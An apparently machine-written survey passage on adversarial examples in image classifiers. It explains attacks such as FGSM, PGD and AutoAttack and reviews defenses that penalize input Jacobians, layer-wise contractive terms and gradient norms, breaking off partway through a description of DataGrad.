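# Contractive, Jacobian and Lipschitz penalties as defenses against adversarial examples

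## Adversarial examples and the case for a smoother network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. In image classification, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defenses since 2014, and one family of them tries to keep small changes in the input from causing large changes in the output. A correct classification made with some margin should then survive any small change to the input. Some of these methods add a term to the training objective that penalizes the network when its output changes steeply with its input. Others restrict the weights so that the output cannot change steeply.

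Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked an image and a wrong label, then looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label. An exact search is too hard for a deep network, so they used an optimizer (L-BFGS) to minimize the size of the change plus the network's loss on the wrong label. They adjusted the balance between the two until the label flipped. This worked on every image they tried. On AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the average change over 64 images was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

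Random changes to an image cause far fewer errors than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small network misclassified every adversarial image made for it, with a typical change of 0.063 per pixel. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

### The layer-by-layer bound

To see how a tiny change could do so much, Szegedy and colleagues followed it through the network one layer at a time. Their tool was the Lipschitz constant of a function, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. A layer $\phi_k$ with Lipschitz constant $L_k$ satisfies

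$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k \|r\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } r,$$

where the bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_k$, adds a constant vector and sets negative results to zero. The constant vector cancels when one subtracts two outputs, and setting negatives to zero never moves two points further apart. That leaves the matrix. The most it can stretch any vector is its spectral norm $\|W_k\|$, which equals its largest singular value, so $L_k \le \|W_k\|$. When layers follow one another the factors multiply, and the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K$.

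For AlexNet's eight weight layers, the bounds ranged from 2.75 in the first convolutional layer to 11 in the fifth. Their product is about 793,000, not counting the factors from the normalization layers. Under this bound, an input change of length 0.001 could move the outputs by almost 800.

Szegedy and colleagues warned against reading too much into such a number. A small enough bound guarantees that no adversarial example exists within a given distance, but a large one does not prove that any exist. The product assumes that every layer stretches a perturbation as much as it can, even though the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. The researchers also suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training, but only in one sentence, as a possible aid to generalization, and they ran no experiment on it.

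### Rare pockets or steep slopes

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain why a network could do well on unseen images but fail on images so close to them. They guessed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of input space. The pockets would be so improbable that an ordinary test image almost never lands in one, yet so densely scattered, like the rational numbers among the reals, that one lies near almost every image. If this is right, smoothing should help, because a function with a limited rate of change cannot have deep, narrow pockets. But a penalty that measures steepness only at the training images might miss a pocket that starts a short distance away from them.

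Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued nearly the opposite in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument depends on how one measures the size of a change. The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of its entries' absolute values, the L2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is its largest absolute entry. An L-infinity limit on changes to an image therefore caps the change in each pixel. It does not limit how many pixels change, as Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples*. Researchers call the attacker's limit the perturbation budget and write it as epsilon ($\epsilon$).

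Take a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, which has ten classes of objects. With three color values per pixel it has 3,072 inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of these inputs and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 raises each input whose weight is positive and lowers each input whose weight is negative. All the contributions now push the same way, and the score moves by

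$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical movement is $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times 8/255$, or about 0.017. The adversarial change has about 55 times the effect, even though it alters every pixel by the same amount.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that the damage grows with the square root of the number of inputs, not in proportion to the number, as Goodfellow and colleagues had concluded. The growth is slower because standard practice gives units with more inputs smaller starting weights, with a typical size proportional to one over the square root of the number of inputs. If the image in the example had four times as many pixels and the weights were half as large, the aligned change would move the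 score by about 1.9, twice as much as before.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over the short distances that matter, because designers choose components that are easy to train and such components are close to linear. When they moved an MNIST image steadily along one adversarial direction, the logits, the network's raw class scores, changed in nearly straight segments, and the network misclassified the image along a broad stretch of the line. Linearity would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues had trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST. Adversarial images made for one network, slightly amplified, raised the other's error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. This would be hard to explain if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets peculiar to each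 network, but two networks that have learned roughly the same weights should be vulnerable in the same directions.

Under the linear account, adversarial examples arise from the classifier's steep slope, which the derivative at the unaltered image measures, so penalizing that derivative addresses the cause directly. The penalty also requires the function to bend more elsewhere, because a purely linear classifier cannot be flat around each training image and still give different images different labels. A network with a hidden layer can, at least in principle, but training may not find such a function. When Goodfellow and colleagues built deep networks from strongly nonlinear units that resist perturbation, every model that was resistant enough had a high training error.

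Later evidence supports a qualified version of the linear account. *Feature Averaging* reviews a line of theory in which even untrained networks with random weights are approximately linear and have a decision boundary close to most inputs. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more pieces along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This refutes the strict claim of a single linear region, but it does not show how far the function is from linear overall, since a path can cross many pieces with nearly equal slopes. In experiments on robust networks, *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that the logits stay close to their linear approximation over a small adversarial step, though less close in some adversarial directions than in others.

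Neither early explanation has won general acceptance. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) saw no consensus on the mechanism and proposed another explanation, in which networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions and an attacker exploits the interference between them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

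### Attacks and the standard test

The linear account led directly to an attack. The input gradient is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size epsilon in every pixel, in the direction of that gradient's sign:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)),$$

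where $J$ is the loss and $y$ the correct label. For a linear score this is the best possible attack within the budget, and it is the sign-aligned change of the example above. With a budget of 0.25 it drove the error of one MNIST network to 89.4%. To first order, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show, the best L-infinity attack raises the loss by epsilon times the L1 norm of the input gradient, and the best L2 attack by epsilon times its L2 norm. Mathematicians call such paired norms dual.

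Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one, recomputes the gradient each time, and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random points around each image and found that it reached similar loss values. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

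In adversarial training, the network learns from images that an attack perturbs as training proceeds. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut their network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise with the same limit per pixel left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, as expected because the effects of random signs tend to cancel. Mądry and colleagues generalized the method to choosing the weights that minimize the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget, which they approximated with PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy of 46%, the share of test images it classified correctly under their strongest attack.

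A defense can report high robust accuracy because the attack used to test it can't follow the model's gradients to adversarial examples that still exist nearby. This is called gradient masking. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, to make such evaluations more reliable. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, a third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model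 from Mądry's group fell by only three percentage points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness, and any smoothness penalty has to compete with the adversarially trained models evaluated on it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 of these models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation budget of 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the 30 robust models average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy.

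### The distance to the decision boundary

An attack succeeds when it carries an image across a decision boundary, the set of points where two classes have equal logits. Two quantities decide how far away that is. The first is the margin, the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. The second comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate. Each row is the gradient of one logit, and the difference between two rows shows how fast the gap between those two logits can close. If $f_y$ is the correct class's logit and $f_j$ a rival's, the distance to their shared boundary is, to first order,

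$$d \approx \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_q}.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the attack, so it is L2 for an L2 attack and L1 for an L-infinity attack. The nearest boundary may belong to a class other than the runner-up, so we take the smallest value over all rival classes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an attack on this formula, which is exact for a linear classifier. For a deep network, the attack steps to the estimated boundary, linearizes again at the new point and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's, so testing with a single gradient step can make a network look more robust than it is. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, used the same formula as a training loss. They stress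 that a large gap between logits is not the same as a large distance in input space, which is impractical to compute exactly for a deep network.

Suppose the margin in the example is 0.5 and the difference between the two gradients has 3,072 entries of size 0.01. The L1 norm of that difference is 30.72, so the boundary lies at an L-infinity distance of 0.5/30.72, or roughly 4/255, well within a budget of 8/255. Training can move the boundary beyond that budget by nearly doubling the margin or nearly halving the gradient difference. A smaller gradient alone doesn't show that the network is more robust, because dividing every logit by ten divides both the gradients and the margins by ten and leaves the boundary where it was.

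### Where a penalty can act

One defense penalizes the size of each hidden layer's derivatives with respect to that layer's input, in the hope that a chain of insensitive layers makes an insensitive network. The deep contractive network of 2014 used this approach.

A second group of methods penalizes only the derivative of the loss, or of the logits, with respect to the image. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived lower bounds on the change needed to alter a classifier's decision on a particular input, and used that analysis to design a penalty on the derivatives of the logits. Like penalties on hidden layers, these penalties measure steepness only at the training images. The network may still be steep between and beyond those images if the effect does not carry over.

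The remaining option is to constrain the weights, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. *Parseval Networks* (2017) limits each layer's factor in the same layer-by-layer product, because the product can grow exponentially with depth. A limit on the weights applies at every input, including those unlike any training image, but it can also be much stricter than the attack requires. Goodfellow and colleagues ran into this problem with a cruder weight penalty. In a linear two-class model, adversarial training subtracts epsilon times the L1 norm of the weights from the margin, and the effect fades once the margin is comfortable. An ordinary L1 penalty on the weights continues to apply however large the margin is. On MNIST, adversarial training worked well with an epsilon of 0.25, while an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error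 on its training data.

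## The layer-by-layer penalty of deep contractive networks

One of the first defenses against adversarial examples used a penalty that researchers had designed for another purpose, learning features from unlabeled images. They did this with autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their own input. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a list of features $h = f(x)$, and the decoder turns the features back into a reconstruction $g(h)$. A classifier can then start from the trained encoder. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, reasoned that good features should hardly change when the input changes slightly. They trained the encoder and decoder to minimize

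$$\sum_x \left( R\big(x, g(f(x))\big) + \lambda \left\| \frac{\partial h}{\partial x} \right\|_F^2 \right),$$

where $R$ is the reconstruction error, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The penalty is called contractive because it makes the encoder pull neighboring inputs closer together.

On its own, the penalty would lead the encoder to give every input the same features. The reconstruction error prevents this, because the decoder can't rebuild different images from identical features. The encoder and decoder also share their weights, so training can't shrink the features in the encoder and enlarge them again in the decoder. The features therefore still respond to changes that distinguish one training image from another, such as a shift or rotation of a digit, but respond much less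 to most other changes.

### Two ways to make a layer insensitive

Rifai and colleagues used sigmoid features. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its slope at the value $h$ is $h(1-h)$. For such a layer the penalty has a simple closed form:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h}{\partial x} \right\|_F^2 = \sum_i \big(h_i(1-h_i)\big)^2 \sum_j W_{ij}^2,$$

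where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to feature $i$. It costs about as much to compute as the reconstruction error.

The formula shows that training can lower the penalty either by shrinking the weights or by pushing the features toward 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. A feature at 0.95 adds about 1/28 as much to the penalty as a feature at 0.5 with the same weights. Training relied heavily on these flat regions. On MNIST, an average of 86% of the contractive autoencoder's features were below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 50% for an ordinary autoencoder and 13% for one with a plain penalty on the squared weights.

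Insensitivity of the second kind may not reach far from the training image. For example, a feature $\operatorname{sigmoid}(z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum that equals 1 at some image, has a slope of about 0.2 there. If training multiplies the weights by ten, the feature becomes $\operatorname{sigmoid}(10z)$ and its slope at the image drops to about 0.0005. But the steepest slope, at $z = 0$, rises from 0.25 to 2.5, and the point where $z = 0$ is as close to the image as before. Rifai and colleagues also measured how strongly the encoder contracts at various distances from an image. The contraction grew stronger with distance in most of the autoencoders they tested, but in the contractive autoencoder it first grew weaker, so the features were least sensitive around the data.

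The contractive penalty was adequate for its original purpose. A classifier that started from the contractive encoder had an error of 1.14% on MNIST, against 1.78% with an ordinary autoencoder. Whether the penalty also helps against an attacker depends on how far the flat region around each training example extends.

### Removing the perturbation first

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, turned to the contractive penalty after another defense failed. They trained four networks on MNIST, attacked them with the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues, and tried to remove the perturbations before classifying the images. The stronger of two blurs reduced the convolutional network's error on adversarial images from 100% to 44%, but raised its error on clean images from 0.9% to 4.0%.

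Gu and Rigazio got much better results with an autoencoder trained to turn adversarial images back into the originals and leave unaltered images as they were. With this autoencoder in front, the networks misclassified between 2.2% and 9.2% of the adversarial images, instead of nearly all of them. It worked even when the adversarial images it was trained on had been made for one network and those it was tested on for another. A standard denoising autoencoder, which learns only to remove random noise, did nearly as well. When it was trained with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the error rates were between 4.9% and 11.5%.

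However, these adversarial images had been made for the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can treat it and the classifier as one longer network and follow the gradient through both. The attack succeeded against this combined network with smaller changes than before. The average change fell from 0.095 to 0.038 for the convolutional network, and by between 41% and 56% for the other three. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder has blind spots because its training did not involve the classification task. They concluded that insensitivity has to be part of the classifier's own training. They also thought that adversarial examples would always exist, so the aim should be to make the smallest successful change larger.

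### From the whole Jacobian to one layer at a time

The penalty that Gu and Rigazio wanted was on the Jacobian of the whole network, from the image $x$ to the output $y$:

$$J(x, t) + \lambda \left\| \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} \right\|_F,$$

where $J$ is the classification loss and $t$ the correct label. To train on this, one has to differentiate a derivative through every layer, as in double backpropagation, and they judged that too expensive. They penalized the derivatives of each layer with respect to its own input instead:

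$$J(x, t) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lambda_j \left\| \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}} \right\|_F, \qquad h_0 = x, \quad h_K = y.$$

They called the result a deep contractive network. Each term has the same form as the penalty of a contractive autoencoder, apart from the square, so it takes little computation.

The chain rule connects the two penalties. The Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and the Frobenius norm of a product is at most the product of the Frobenius norms:

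$$\left\| \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} \right\|_F \le \prod_{j=1}^{K} \left\| \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}} \right\|_F.$$

The penalty adds the norms rather than multiplying them, but a small sum also guarantees a small product, because if the $K$ norms add up to $S$, their product is at most $(S/K)^K$. This bound holds only at the image where one computes the derivatives, unlike the bound from the weight matrices.

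The bound can also be very loose. The Jacobian of a layer that copies 100 numbers has a Frobenius norm of 10, although the layer doesn't stretch anything. Three such layers give a bound of 1,000, while the Jacobian of all three combined still has a norm of 10. So the penalty discourages a layer from passing on information, even if it amplifies nothing.

It also charges for sensitivity that never reaches the output. Suppose a network has two inputs and two layers. The first layer computes $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = 5x_2$, and the second computes $y_1 = \max(0, h_1)$ and $y_2 = \max(0, h_2 - 10)$. At the input $(1, 1)$ the layers' Jacobians and their product are

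$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial h} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second output stays at zero until $x_2$ exceeds 2, so small changes to $x_2$ have no effect here. A penalty on the whole Jacobian would be 1. The layer-wise penalty is $\sqrt{26} + 1$, or about 6.1, nearly all of it due to the weight of 5. The penalty therefore pushes training toward shrinking that weight, even though the network may need it to classify other inputs, with a larger $x_2$, correctly. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that their penalty limits the network's capacity and doesn't guarantee the best solution to the original problem.

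Two of their four networks used rectified linear units (ReLU), which set negative results to zero, as in the example. A unit's slope is 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't, so the squared Frobenius norm of a ReLU layer's Jacobian is the sum of the squared weights into the active units. In those layers the contractive penalty is close to weight decay, the standard penalty on squared weights, except that it skips the weights into units that are inactive for the current image.

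### Results on MNIST

Gu and Rigazio trained each network with the penalty until its accuracy was close to the original's, and then attacked it again. The attack still succeeded on every image but needed larger changes. The table gives the average change, which they call distortion, and the error on clean images.

| Network | Clean error, original | Clean error, with penalty | Distortion, original | Distortion, with penalty |
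|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Classifier on 400 autoencoder features | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional network | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The distortion rose by 27% in the smallest network, but by only 12% in the convolutional one and 8% in the one built on autoencoder features. All four ended up between 0.102 and 0.107, so the penalty helped the weakest networks most. Three of the four also made a quarter to a third more errors on clean images. Gu and Rigazio described this as no significant loss, which is fair in absolute terms, since the largest increase was half a percentage point. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and these results don't show how much the same penalty would reduce accuracy on a harder one.

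Gu and Rigazio also compared the penalty with a much simpler method, adding Gaussian noise during training. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, had worked out what such noise does to an autoencoder. The first-order effects cancel on average, because the noise is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. What remains is a second-order term, $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the loss's second derivatives, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the loss is the squared error and the network already fits its data well, this is roughly

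$$\sigma^2 \left\| \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} \right\|_F^2.$$

Training with small amounts of noise therefore acts like penalizing the whole input-output Jacobian, which is what Gu and Rigazio originally wanted to do. They preferred an explicit penalty because training with noise takes many passes over the data.

In the network with 200 units per layer, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.095, with a clean error of 1.8%. Adding noise to the hidden layers as well raised the distortion to 0.099 and the clean error to 2.0%. The contractive penalty gave a distortion of 0.102, also with a clean error of 2.0%, so noise alone produced about four fifths of the penalty's gain. The penalty and input noise together gave a distortion of 0.108, with a clean error of 2.2%.

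The penalty barely beat training with noise, which is a weak result because noise gave almost no protection against FGSM in the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues. Those experiments used different networks and a different attack, so the comparison is indirect, but the penalty probably wouldn't have done well against FGSM either.

### What the distortion figures measure

Gu and Rigazio define distortion as the mean of the squared pixel changes. Szegedy and colleagues, whose procedure they followed, used the square root of that mean, and Gu and Rigazio's numbers only make sense if they did too. For networks with the same numbers of units, Szegedy and colleagues reported distortions of 0.058, 0.065 and 0.086, while Gu and Rigazio reported 0.084, 0.087 and 0.098. If Gu and Rigazio's values were mean squares, their typical change per pixel would be about 0.3, several times larger than in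 Szegedy and colleagues' results.

The size of the images also indicates that the formula in Gu and Rigazio's text almost certainly just lacks a square root. An MNIST digit, as a vector of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, has a Euclidean length of roughly 9. With the root, a distortion of 0.095 is a change of length 2.7, a little under 30% of the digit's length, while without it the change would be more than 90% as long as the digit. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the L-BFGS attack on their own convolutional MNIST network, the average change was 25% of the image's length. The root affects how to read the results, because if the distortions were mean squares, the 27% gain would be an increase of only 13% in the length of the change.

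A more serious problem is the choice of attack constant, which sets how much weight the attack gives to the size of the change relative to the loss on the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues adjusted this constant for every image. To save time, Gu and Rigazio used a single constant for each network, chosen to keep the changes small while making the network misclassify at least 99% of the images. The most resistant images thus determine the constant for all the others, and the attack changes easier images more than it has to. The average distortion could rise because a few images became harder to attack, even if the decision boundary had hardly moved for the rest.

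The gains are also small compared with the differences between attacks. On their convolutional MNIST network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's changes averaged 20% of the image's norm, a fifth smaller than L-BFGS's. The contractive penalty improved Gu and Rigazio's convolutional network by only 12%. A gain of this size could easily come from an imprecise attack.

Gu and Rigazio reported only averages, so we can't tell how many images would have survived an attack with a fixed budget. It would also have been useful to compare the penalty with stronger weight decay, since the two are so similar in ReLU layers. Szegedy and colleagues had already shown that very strong weight decay raises the distortion of a linear classifier from 0.062 to 0.14, but also raises its test error from 7.4% to 20%. A larger distortion is therefore easy to get by giving up accuracy. Gu and Rigazio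 gave up much less, but they reported only one penalty setting per network, so their results don't show how much more robustness a stronger penalty would have given.

### How other researchers judged it

Only weeks later, Goodfellow and colleagues credited Gu and Rigazio with some of the "first steps" toward resistant models, but noted that no model had yet resisted adversarial examples while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, thought the contractive network seemed more robust, but objected that it relies on a series of approximations, usually loses accuracy and is slow to train. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed a rival defense and criticized the contractive network mainly for the loss of capacity that Gu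 and Rigazio had admitted.

In *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016) described the layer-wise penalty as a shallow approximation to a penalty on the gradient through the whole network. They showed how to train with the full penalty using two forward and two backward passes per update, which removed much of the reason for the approximation. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) found the contractive network reasonably robust to L-BFGS attacks, but noted that researchers had since introduced many stronger attacks.

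### DREG, a version from 2026

The layer-wise penalty returned in 2026 under the name DREG, short for differential or derivative regularization. Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, first used it in networks whose units compute learned cubic polynomials. That version penalizes the Jacobian of each layer's output with respect to the network's input, so the last term covers the whole network. It computes these Jacobians during the forward pass, which avoids double backpropagation but multiplies the computation in that pass by roughly the number of inputs, 784 for MNIST.

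Martnishn and Anderson argue that if every layer's own Jacobian has a small Frobenius norm, the product of those norms bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. This holds only if the norms are small at every possible input, but training checks them only at the data. A cubic polynomial cannot meet that condition, because its slope grows without limit as its input grows. In their MNIST measurements on a polynomial network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, the penalty cut the average size of the input gradient from 0.224 to 0.109 and the largest from 26.9 to 5.0. With 128 and 64 units, the average fell from 0.135 to 0.092, but the largest rose from 12.5 to 19.7. The largest gradient is more informative than the average because an attacker benefits from the steep places.

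Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, simplified the penalty a month later to

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_i \phi'(z_{j,i})^2 \, \|W_{j,i}\|^2,$$

where $\phi'(z_{j,i})$ is the slope of unit $i$ in layer $j$ and $W_{j,i}$ is the row of weights leading into it. This is the average of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, and for a single sigmoid layer it is exactly the formula of Rifai and colleagues. It is also Gu and Rigazio's penalty with squared norms and equal weights, though Martnishn cites only the contractive autoencoder.

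Martnishn tested DREG in 960 training runs, which combined six regularizer settings (including no regularizer), four activation functions, eight datasets and five random seeds. The datasets covered handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings, written reviews, wine quality and incomes. All the networks were small, with two or three hidden layers. DREG had the highest average accuracy at 76.70%, compared with 76.27% without any regularizer. Its lead over dropout, which switches off random units during training, and over spectral normalization, which limits each layer's weight matrix, was not statistically significant. On clean data, DREG was slightly more accurate than no regularizer, 77.61% against 77.39%, so a mild layer-wise penalty doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy in small networks.

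The experiments used deliberately wrong labels for 40% of the MNIST training images and added random noise to the heartbeat recordings, but included no adversarial attack. Martnishn cautions against extending the results to adversarial perturbations without further tests.

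## Penalizing the gradient of the loss

Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, had already used a penalty closely related to the one that Gu and Rigazio thought took too much computation. They reasoned that a slight change to a character should hardly change a network's output, so they added a term to the training loss that depends on the network's derivatives with respect to its input. A year later, Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, reported significant gains with several architectures and test sets. Nobody had yet described adversarial examples in neural networks, and Drucker and Le Cun aimed only to improve accuracy on new data.

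### One step of double backpropagation

Double backpropagation trains a network to minimize

$$J(x,y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_x J(x,y)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $J$ is the ordinary loss, $\nabla_x J$ is the input gradient and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is a single number, so one backward pass gives its whole input gradient, however many classes there are.

A network with one weight is enough to illustrate a training step. Let its output be $wx$ and its loss $\tfrac12(wx-t)^2$, with $w=2$, $x=1$, a target $t=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$.

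1. The forward pass computes the output, 2, and the loss, 0.5.
2. A backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight, as in ordinary training, and continues down to the input. The results are 1 for the weight and 2 for the input.
3. The penalty is $0.05 \times 2^2 = 0.2$.
4. A second backward pass differentiates this penalty with respect to the weight, which gives 0.6. The total derivative is 1.6 instead of 1, so the optimizer lowers the weight further than the loss alone would require.

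The last step is the expensive one, because the penalty already contains a derivative. Written out in full, it needs a second derivative for every pair of a weight and an input. A network with a million weights and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image has about three billion such pairs. Fortunately, training only needs the product of this huge matrix with the input gradient $g$, and the product has a simple meaning:

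$$\nabla_w\, \tfrac12\|g\|_2^2 = \frac{d}{d\phi}\, \nabla_w J(x+\phi g, y)\Big|_{\phi=0}, \qquad g \text{ held fixed on the right.}$$

It measures how fast the weight gradient changes as the image moves along the input gradient. In *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, Flake and Pearlmutter showed how to compute it exactly with one extra forward pass and one extra backward pass, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary one.

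Flake and Pearlmutter described the method as a combination of weight decay and training with noise. Unlike weight decay, it penalizes large derivatives explicitly, and unlike training with noise, it needs no random samples. In a linear model, small weights and small derivatives are equivalent, but in a nonlinear network large weights need not produce large derivatives. Drucker and Le Cun found that their penalty made the weights smaller, which kept the neurons in the nearly linear part of their range. By contrast, the contractive autoencoder pushed most of its features into the flat ends of the sigmoid.

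Modern classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With this loss, a network can lower the penalty just by becoming more confident. In a linear model with two classes, weights $w$ and a margin of $m$, the input gradient has length $\|w\|/(1+e^m)$. At a margin of 5, that is about $0.0067\,\|w\|$. Doubling every weight doubles the margin and shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 74, but leaves the decision boundary unchanged. A small loss gradient is therefore weak evidence that the boundary is far away. Lyu and colleagues saw a benefit in the same property because, like adversarial training, the penalty fades on images that the network already classifies well.

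### From a worst-case attack to a penalty

Lyu and colleagues started from the attacker's problem. They wanted the weights that minimize the loss under the worst perturbation within a budget, which is the objective that Mądry and colleagues later approximated with PGD. Since the worst perturbation is hard to find, they replaced the loss around each image with its linear approximation:

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

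The attacker now only has to make the sum as large as possible. With an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, no term can exceed $\epsilon|g_i|$, and the attacker reaches this limit in every term by setting $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$. The loss rises by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, and the perturbation is exactly that of FGSM. With an L2 budget, the sum is largest when $\delta$ points along $g$, and the loss rises by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. With an L1 budget, the attacker spends everything on the pixel with the largest derivative, for a rise of $\epsilon\|g\|_\infty$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state the general rule, in which an attack limited in the $p$-norm meets the gradient's dual norm:

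$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \big[J(x+\delta) - J(x)\big] \approx \epsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The connection to adversarial training takes one more line. Suppose a network trains on the average of its loss on a clean image and its loss on the same image after a one-step attack. To first order,

$$\tfrac12 J(x) + \tfrac12 J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|g\|_q .$$

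For small enough $\epsilon$, training on one-step attacks is thus the same as penalizing the dual norm of the input gradient with weight $\epsilon/2$. FGSM training corresponds to an L1 penalty, and training on one-step L2 attacks to an L2 penalty. Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation differs from the L2 penalty only in squaring the norm.

Ororbia and colleagues reached the same connection from the computational side. They called their method DataGrad, and it needs no second derivatives because it estimates the change in the weight gradient from two ordinary passes. For an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, it works as follows:

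1. Compute the loss on the image $x$ and backpropagate to both the weights and the input.
2. Take a step of size $\phi$ along the sign of the input gradient, which gives a new image $\hat{x} = x + \phi\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$.
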